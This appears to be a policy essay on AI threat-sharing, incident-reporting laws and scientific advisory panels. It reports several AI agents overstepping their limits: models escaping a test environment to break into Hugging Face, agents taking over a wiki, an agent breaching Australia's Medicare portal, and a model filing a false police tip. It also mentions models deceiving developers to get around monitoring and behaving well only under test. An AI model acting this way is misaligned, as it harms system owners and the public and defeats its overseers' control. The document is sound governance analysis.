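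WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) told the water sector about the September advisory two days after it was published, but such speed is only weak evidence that a centre works. Few water companies could do much about distillation, and those that receive many such notices may overlook one about their own pumps. Meserole warned Congress about this problem and wanted channels to favour useful signals over volume. A better measure would be how many recipients had the flaw and repaired it before an attack, but a centre can count only the repairs that members report, and prevented attacks are even harder to count.

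The United States has planned a centre of this kind for AI, the AI-ISAC, to pass warnings about AI security between critical sectors. ProMarket, a website about competition policy, still described it as a plan in the first half of 2026. The centre could reach hospitals and power companies that use AI but will never join the Forum. Meserole prefers existing channels, and this is a fair argument against the AI-ISAC because a new centre needs time to earn trust. The existing ISACs could perhaps distribute AI warnings sooner, if the AI companies agreed to supply them.

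The 2015 act would protect only some of that exchange. Felstead sees some merit in the view that the act already covers part of what AI companies want to share. A list of network addresses used in a break-in fits the act well, but a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a virus fits less easily because the danger has little to do with computer security.

Congress now keeps the act in force through short extensions. The current one runs only to 11 December 2026, and industry groups want Congress to renew the act's protections until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The act has lapsed several times in two years, partly because of opposition from Senator Rand Paul, even though the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years. *Major cyber info-sharing law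 would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the act again, to 19 March. With such short extensions, lawyers who have to approve each exchange can't plan far ahead, and an AI exemption modelled on the act could have the same problem if Congress gave it an expiry date.

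## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

Sharing warnings is voluntary, but some laws require a company to report an incident when its AI system has caused serious harm or, in a few cases, nearly caused it. Reporting duties for frontier AI are in force in California and the European Union, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. Deadlines range from one to fifteen days. The laws define incidents narrowly, so some of the best-known incidents of 2026 may not have qualified.

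### What the laws require

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
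- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which it gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. It is unclear whether the second item on the list covers any harm that comes from such a risk or only harm on that scale, and a developer that would rather not report has a reason to prefer the narrower reading. The deception item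 is the only one that doesn't require harm.

Both acts cover companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A hospital or bank that only uses such a model does not have to report under either act.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones, and requires their providers to report "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice for these models, which companies sign voluntarily, sets the deadlines in days.

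| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
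| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | The same harms; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: no fixed number of days. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | Applies since August 2025; the AI Office can enforce the Act's duty since 2 August 2026 |
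| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies as in California | Amended in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

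When the clock starts matters as much as the number of days allowed. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company could not gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

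The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules on which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore tells firms that the reporting duty in Article 73 of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Many guides to the Act still give the old start date of August 2026. The omnibus did not postpone the reporting duty for general-purpose models, which is the one that matters for frontier AI.

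The American acts face a different uncertainty, because a federal law could later replace them. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the New York act as in tension with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law in place of many state ones. In September Kitson expected no AI legislation from Congress before the end of the year, so both acts probably still stand. Each also allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, though New York would still want copies of the reports.

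### What happens to a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office need not review those reports. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the public will learn about them mainly from an anonymised annual summary, which the office must produce from January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later.

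Neither act's reporting section requires the state to find out why an incident happened or lets it order the company to fix the cause, though New York's new office can write rules that require more information after an incident. In both states, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to report, and New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. These sums are small for large developers, which the acts define as companies with revenues above $500 million.

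The EU's AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, and the European Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules for such models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

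In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be.

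It was less clear whether a second case had to be reported. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with messages, and in September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report about it. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a wiki with messages is hardly serious damage to property. The code of practice may have made OpenAI more willing to report, because it states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

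The Commission did not say when it received the report or which provision OpenAI had filed it under, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Hennis does cite Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. The Commission could publish the date it receives each report, since the date reveals no trade secrets.

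By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the reporting duty was not capturing most of them, since otherwise the Commission would already have had a good idea of the total. Several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market.

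### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows the uses and limits of the deadlines. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

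Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
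| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that its model could make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or login details. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the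 late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

None of the duties in the first table required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. Suppose, however, that they had all covered the breach, and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August. (It may have known somewhat earlier.)

| Duty | Report due | Days before the actual email | Would the breach have qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|
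| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | Almost certainly not |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 | Possibly |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | Almost certainly not |
| EU Article 73, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | No, because the agent was not a high-risk system |

Any of the deadlines would have led to an earlier report, but most of the definitions would have excluded the breach. The American acts do mention cyberattacks that an AI carries out without human oversight, which fairly describes this one. But they count such an attack only if it is linked to a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and nobody has suggested that reading the settings of a statistics portal posed such a risk. There is also no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. SB 53 was already in force in June, so this is a real gap in the law.

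The EU code is the most likely to apply, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI has signed it. But it is debatable whether this breach was "serious", since OpenAI found no sign of access to personal records. It also happened outside the EU, to a system with no obvious European users. OpenAI's agent was for internal use, but OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office even though the models involved were also for internal use.

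A report under any of these laws would still have gone to officials in California, New York or the EU, and none of the laws obliges them to tell the Australian government about a flaw in an Australian server. SB 53 lists the bodies to which California may forward a report, and the list does not include foreign governments. For an incident like this, the most useful duty would be to notify the owner of the system that the AI broke into. OpenAI did not need to understand why its agent had misbehaved to tell the agency about the flaw in its server.

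The first 54 days of the 83-day delay, about two-thirds of it, passed before the incident was discovered. Only better monitoring of the agent could have shortened that period, since a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not cover it. METR's measure of time horizons grows by a factor of about 1.7 in 83 days, so OpenAI's internal agents were probably a good deal more capable by the time Australia heard about the incident.

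The Australian side lost time as well. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours until a daily check. It then took more than a week to reach the people responsible for national cyber security. A legal duty to report would at least have given OpenAI an official address to write to. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

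A similar but smaller incident happened in Philadelphia in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described this and other unintended actions on real websites in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did no harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. None of the laws would have required a report, because no one was hurt and the tip misled no investigation. A slightly more believable tip might have led detectives to spend weeks investigating an innocent person.

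### Public records of incidents

Confidential reports to a regulator do little for researchers or other companies. Two public collections of incidents, which work quite differently, are meant to give them more information.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is largely automatic. Every day, software scans large numbers of news articles, picks out those that seem to describe harm involving AI, groups articles about the same event, and sorts the events by features such as type of harm and industry. The monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which one plausibly could have. The false tip in Philadelphia would be closer to a hazard.

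The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, now runs the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news story. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one already in the database, and then write a short summary. The database accepts alleged harms and near-harms, so an entry does not prove that an AI system was at fault.

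People often cite the number of entries in these collections as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. It can't show that. The expected number of entries is roughly

**N × d × c**

where N is the number of incidents that really happen, d is the share that someone detects, and c is the share of those that reach the press and then the collection. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in a year, someone detects 20% of them, and 10% of those become entries. The collection then gains 20 entries. If companies start searching their old records the following year and detection rises to 40%, it gains 40, although no more incidents have occurred. The Medicare breach came to light in just this way. It existed for three months before any newspaper could write about it, and a careless reader of the figures might think it happened in September.

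Press coverage also skews the collections, because journalists write more about famous companies, strange behaviour and events in countries with many reporters. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably get an entry, while a hiring system that quietly rejects qualified applicants in a small country probably won't. Even a complete count would not show whether AI was becoming safer to use, because use is growing fast. If incidents doubled while use tripled, the number of incidents per use would fall by a third. The collections are much better at showing how AI systems fail than how often. A company that wants to know what could go wrong with a medical chatbot, for example, will find real cases in both.

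The OECD has also tried to make reports comparable. Its common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 things that a report might include, seven of them mandatory, so that regulators in different countries can combine their records. The framework doesn't require anyone to report. The European Commission wants its own reporting to match the framework and the monitor where possible. That would be valuable because official reports, unlike news stories, could eventually come from a known group of companies that must report events meeting a fixed definition and face penalties if they don't. But the definition has to cover enough events to produce useful data, and one limited to the worst catastrophes may produce no reports at all.

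### What aviation does with near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

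The United States responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, funds it, but NASA runs it. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so they have less to fear from reporting honestly.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake sends NASA a report. At least two analysts, typically with long careers in aviation, read it, and they may phone the person who sent it with questions. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The analysts then remove identifying details and add the report to a public database.

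The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it. If it learns of the violation some other way, it will usually not fine them or suspend their licence, provided that they reported within ten days and the violation was unintentional. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Airlines must notify federal investigators of accidents immediately, through a separate system.

AI has the beginnings of a compulsory reporting system, but hardly anything like NASA's voluntary one. The EU code assures companies that a report is not an admission, which is much weaker than a promise not to punish them. As Hennis notes, the code asks companies to consider near misses when they identify risks and reassess their safety measures. This requires them to keep track of near misses, but not to report them. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and California's attorney general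 will publish an anonymised summary of their reports from 2027, but that channel is designed for whistleblowers. An engineer who forgot to turn off an agent's internet access and wants others to avoid the same mistake has no obvious place to send a report.

The separation between analyst and regulator seems the easiest part of aviation's system to copy. A national AI institute could play NASA's role, since it has technical staff and no power to fine anyone. It would see near misses from several companies and might notice, for instance, that agents at three of them had begun to break into websites when ordinary searches failed. AISI's staff would also understand a company's embarrassment, because they had to report a testing incident of their own in July. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends voluntary channels for near misses, and an institute could run one and still give regulators regular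 summaries.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI incident reporting. American airlines employ tens of thousands of pilots, so NASA can usually hide who wrote a report by removing a few details. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and their models and products are distinctive enough that a competitor could often guess which company a report was about. Publishing the reports is also riskier. A report about a confusing runway sign helps pilots without helping criminals, but one that explains how an agent got past a company's monitoring could be an information hazard.

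Reporting schemes also have to decide who deserves protection. A pilot who reports a mistake is usually one tired or confused person, whereas an AI company may have chosen to run a powerful agent with its safeguards off and its internet access on, and to save money on monitoring. If reporting automatically protected the company, it could take that risk and then avoid penalties by filing a report. It would make more sense to protect individual employees fully and to limit the company's protection to prompt reports of near misses. Once someone outside the company has suffered serious harm, the ordinary rules should apply, as they do after a plane crash.

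### Quick reports or careful ones

AI companies object that short deadlines lead to poor reports. Three days after an incident, a company may not know whether its model, a customer's software or a human attacker caused it. If it guesses wrong, the authority may investigate the wrong cause, and other companies may rush to fix a flaw they don't have. The engineers writing the report are often the ones needed to contain the damage. Companies might also protect themselves by reporting everything, which would make the important cases harder to find.

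These drawbacks are real, but the laws avoid most of them by requiring little at first. California and New York require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later. The EU code requires more but spreads it across an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about deadlines that assume a finished analysis is sound advice for future laws, but it is a weak argument against these because none of them requires a full explanation in the first few days.

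AISI's testing incident supports the same conclusion, since its first brief account was useful long before AISI could explain the model's behaviour. Requiring an explanation within a week would have led AISI to guess, and letting it wait to report until it had an explanation would have left everyone else unaware of the incident until late October.

The harm a delay causes depends on what the recipient could have done with the time. The difference between New York's three-day deadline and California's fifteen-day one hardly matters for understanding where AI is heading, since METR's measure grows by about 2% in three days and 10% in fifteen. But it matters a great deal to the owner of a vulnerable server. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after recording the breach, and anyone else who found the flaw in the Medicare portal could have used it in the meantime. If a warning had turned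 out to be mistaken, the agency would have spent a few days checking it.

The best arrangement is therefore probably a very short deadline for a brief notice and a longer one for the explanation. New York's 72 hours looks reasonable for the notice, and the EU code's 60 days for the final report. Companies should have to report more kinds of incidents than either American act requires. These could include any case in which an AI system breaks into someone else's computers, even if no one can show harm, because the victim often needs the warning before anyone knows how bad the harm is.

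A wider reporting trigger would produce more reports, which someone would have to read. The Medicare email described a serious flaw in plain language, but it sat unread for a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Governments that want faster reports will need people on duty to receive them and a list of whom to call next.

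## Scientific panels that advise governments

Governments need to know what hundreds of studies, test results and incidents show together, and few of them employ people who could work that out. Scientific panels read the existing evidence for them and write down what it supports. Three panels matter most for frontier AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report and has the backing of about 30 countries. A United Nations panel published its first findings in July 2026. An EU panel can send a warning about a particular model straight to the regulator.

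### How scattered studies become an agreed finding

An assessment starts with a mandate, in which governments decide what the experts should study and what they must exclude. The UN General Assembly, for instance, told its panel not to cover military uses of AI. The experts are then chosen, usually based on their countries and fields as well as their skill, and checked for conflicts of interest.

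The experts next have to agree on what counts as evidence. Climate assessments rely mostly on peer-reviewed papers. AI panels can hardly be so strict, since peer review can take a year and by then companies may have replaced the models a paper tested. In its preliminary report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites journal articles, preprints (papers put online before peer review), the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a technical report by Anthropic on one of its own models.

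The experts then weigh studies that disagree. One study the UN panel used found that employment had fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel reported both results and concluded that the same technology can have different effects in different institutional settings. That explanation is possible, but the American figure covers only the youngest workers, so the contrast may have as much to do with age as with institutions. Elsewhere in the report, the panel more carefully acknowledges that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market.

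In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which takes days of negotiation but makes the text hard for them to disown later. The scientific panels on AI give governments much less control over the wording.

The writers also have to say how sure they are. IPCC authors use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The UN panel uses ordinary words in its executive summary, writing for example that AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings". A minister who reads the three hedges in that sentence ("may", "roughly" and "some") still won't know how confident the panel is. A probability scale would be more useful, but a vague word is better than a made-up number when there is too little data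 to support a scale, which is the case for many questions about AI.

Panels assess existing research rather than doing new research. For example, METR timed people and AI models on the same tasks, and a panel compares the trend METR found with other evidence and judges how far to trust it. Panels also try to avoid policy advice, such as recommending that the law require testing before release, so that governments that disagree about regulation can still accept the same account of the facts. This is hard to do consistently. The UN panel calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but when it describes how few languages and cultures AI systems reflect, it adds that "proactive investment is needed", which is very close to a recommendation.

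### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The interim version, published in May 2024, described scientific understanding of how general-purpose AI works, what it can do and how it affects society as "very limited".

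More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India (PR Newswire, 2026). Some came from industry and civil society. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an Expert Advisory Panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Australia's was Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

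According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), government nominees provided "technical feedback only", and the independent experts had full discretion over the content of the second edition. A nominee can therefore point out that a draft misreads a study, but can't strike out a finding the government dislikes. The disadvantage is that nominating someone commits a government to very little. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the summaries later, but a government that only sent an expert to comment on the AI report can ignore it.

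The finding on programming shows how much can change between editions. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues put the length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete at about half an hour of a person's time, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase, which means a doubling every seven or eight months at the slowest. (An agent has to succeed more often to count as reliable than it does for METR's usual 50% time horizon, so METR's headline figures are longer.)

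The first Key Update to the International AI Safety Report came out in October 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). This shorter report covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the monitoring of AI systems. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They were a recent development with uncertain implications when the annual report's first edition came out, but by October 2025 millions of people were using them daily.

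| Publication | Date | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | |
| First edition | January 2025 | About 8 months |
| First Key Update, on capabilities and risks | October 2025 | About 8½ months |
| Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | November 2025 | About 1 month |
| Second edition | February 2026 | About 2 months |

As of December 2026, the second edition is still the latest full one. If time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since it appeared, they are now about seven times as long. Readers can still use it to learn how AI might help someone attack a computer network, or why safeguards fail, but they need newer sources to learn what current models can do.

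### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel took longer to set up. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces it to an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres created in 2023. That body recommended both a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and member states accepted both in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led difficult negotiations over the terms, and the General Assembly established the panel in August 2025.

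The General Assembly appointed the 40 candidates Guterres proposed in February 2026, according to the United Nations. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour. The panel has two members from the United States, despite that country's opposition, and two from China. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

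Members serve three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. But Minkara notes on the site of the UN's information centre in Washington that they come from companies and governments as well as universities and civil society. Some may therefore have employers with a stake in the findings.

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Three months is very fast for a UN body. The panel saved time partly by leaving wider consultation with outside experts until later, and partly by working by "broad consensus", which doesn't require every member to endorse every point, so a single objection could not delay the whole report.

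Much of the UN panel's preliminary report concerns what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma": policymakers need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but it may arrive too late to act on. The members complain that companies design most of the safety evaluations for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. The members also do not know how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, and they found little evidence on whether existing rules and codes for AI work.

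Governments with their own AI institutes already know most of this, so the report should be more useful to the many that have none. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions about governing AI.

Parts of the report became dated within months. The panel cited an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months, and expected that if this continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was already under four months, and the best public models could complete tasks that take people about three working days with a 50% success rate.

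The panel presents its findings to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every member state can speak there, but the meeting cannot bind any of them. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the preliminary report came out, which left delegations from small countries little time to study it. The second is planned for May 2027 in New York, according to beSpacific, a research blog.

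On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Summit participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and regional pools of AI chips for countries that lack computing power.

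The deadline looks very ambitious. States needed about 11 months to agree on the terms of a panel that has no power over anyone, and a framework with testing and oversight would require far more of them. They would also be negotiating with what little evidence the panel found about which rules work.

According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. He also warned about AI in military targeting and in the command of nuclear weapons, but the panel's mandate does not allow it to study either. If the framework is to cover war, governments will need evidence on these uses from another source.

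### The EU panel and its qualified alerts

The EU's scientific panel has the more specific job of helping the AI Office enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on how to evaluate and classify models, and the Commission can appoint them to evaluate models on its behalf.

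The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars from membership anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one that could affect their independence, and it requires experts to publish a declaration of interests. At least four-fifths of the experts must be nationals of the EU or of associated countries such as Norway. That leaves at most 12 places for everyone else, including people from the United States and China, where companies develop almost all the leading models.

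What sets this panel apart is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that the AI Office has to answer. It works as follows:

1. Members suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes the second if training took more than 10^25 computing operations.
2. They write an alert that names the provider and sets out the facts and their reasons.
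3. A majority of the panel, at least 31 of the 60, votes to send it through a secure channel.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has received everything.
5. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to reduce the risk, and in a serious case the Commission can have the model withdrawn from the market. Three panel members advise on these measures.

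An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

The two-week limit makes an alert much faster than any annual report, but there is no limit on how long members can take to gather evidence and persuade 30 colleagues. The rules may also discourage members from starting, because the Commission pays experts for work that the AI Office has requested and apparently doesn't pay them for alerts they draft on their own initiative.

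Getting evidence could be even harder. A panel member in charge of a task can ask the Commission to demand information from a company if a third of the panel supports the request, but the AI Office may refuse. If it agrees, only that member and up to two colleagues may read the documents. This protects trade secrets, but most members will later vote on an alert without having seen the evidence for it, and a cautious member could reasonably vote no for that reason.

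It is unclear whether the panel has used its power to issue alerts. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview from artificialintelligenceact.eu dated 7 July, mentions none, but the members had then been in office for only five weeks, and the AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August. Later alerts might not be public, because the panel's secretariat may withhold opinions that would reveal confidential business information. The Commission could still publish the number of alerts and how it resolved them.

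### How far the climate comparison holds

Supporters of a global AI panel often cite the IPCC. Seven years after governments created it, the IPCC found "a discernible human influence on global climate", a conclusion that governments with very different interests could accept. In 2024, researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative examined whether AI could have a similar panel. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* summarises their analysis.

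AI panels differ from the IPCC most in who holds the evidence. The IPCC can rely mostly on public and academic research, and anyone who doubts a temperature record can usually download the data. Companies hold much of the evidence on AI, and a review of major developers found that they published almost nothing about the effects of their products. According to the UN panel, 91% of the notable models of 2025 came from the private sector. A panel with no one from industry would lack people who know how the newest models behave, but one with too many industry members could end up repeating what companies want to hear. The EU keeps company staff off its panel but lets the panel request company documents. That seems better than relying on companies' goodwill, but no other panel is backed by a regulator.

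Forecasting is also weaker in AI than in climate science, which has large datasets and models that project decades ahead. AI researchers have no accepted method for long-range forecasts, and expert estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability can differ by decades or centuries. An AI panel can describe this disagreement but can't resolve it by collecting more opinions.

The Carnegie and Oxford researchers worried most about time. Climate scientists took about ten years to get from their first meeting in Villach to the IPCC's first report, while some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI within three years. Governments have moved faster than the climate precedent suggested. The UN went from setting up an advisory body to publishing a preliminary report in under three years, and an interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out six months after the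 Bletchley summit.

Findings about AI go out of date faster than findings about climate. The IPCC's conclusion about human influence on the climate still holds three decades later, whereas the UN panel's doubling time was behind METR's latest estimate within five months. But an explanation of why a model might behave well only when it detects a test could stay useful for years, even if the share of models that do so changes monthly. A slow panel should probably spend most of its effort on explanations like this and refer readers to a regularly updated source for benchmark scores.

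### One global body or several

The 2024 analysis recommended dividing the work. The UN would bring governments together and build agreement on broad questions, which takes time, while another organisation would assess the extreme risks of powerful AI on a shorter schedule and feed its results into the UN's work. The researchers considered the OECD, the network of AI safety institutes and the International Science Council as hosts for the faster body, but found that none was clearly the best choice. They thought the institutes could help manage input from industry. The International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is inside the British institute, now does much of this faster work.

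There are good arguments for a single body instead of several panels. Few people are qualified to write these assessments, and each new panel takes more of their time. A small foreign ministry can follow one report more easily than three. If two panels disagree, a government that dislikes one conclusion can quote the other.

But a single body would be easier to block. The United States voted against the UN panel, and if that panel were the only one, a dispute over its budget or membership could leave every country without an assessment. A single body would also have to work at one pace. Forty experts from every region need time to agree on how AI affects jobs and children, but a warning about a new model's hacking ability should be issued sooner.

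The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel provide less of a check on each other than two fully separate bodies would. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the report as its source for the claim that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. This overlap saves effort and keeps the two from contradicting each other by accident, but a government that finds the same conclusion in both should not treat it as two independent confirmations.

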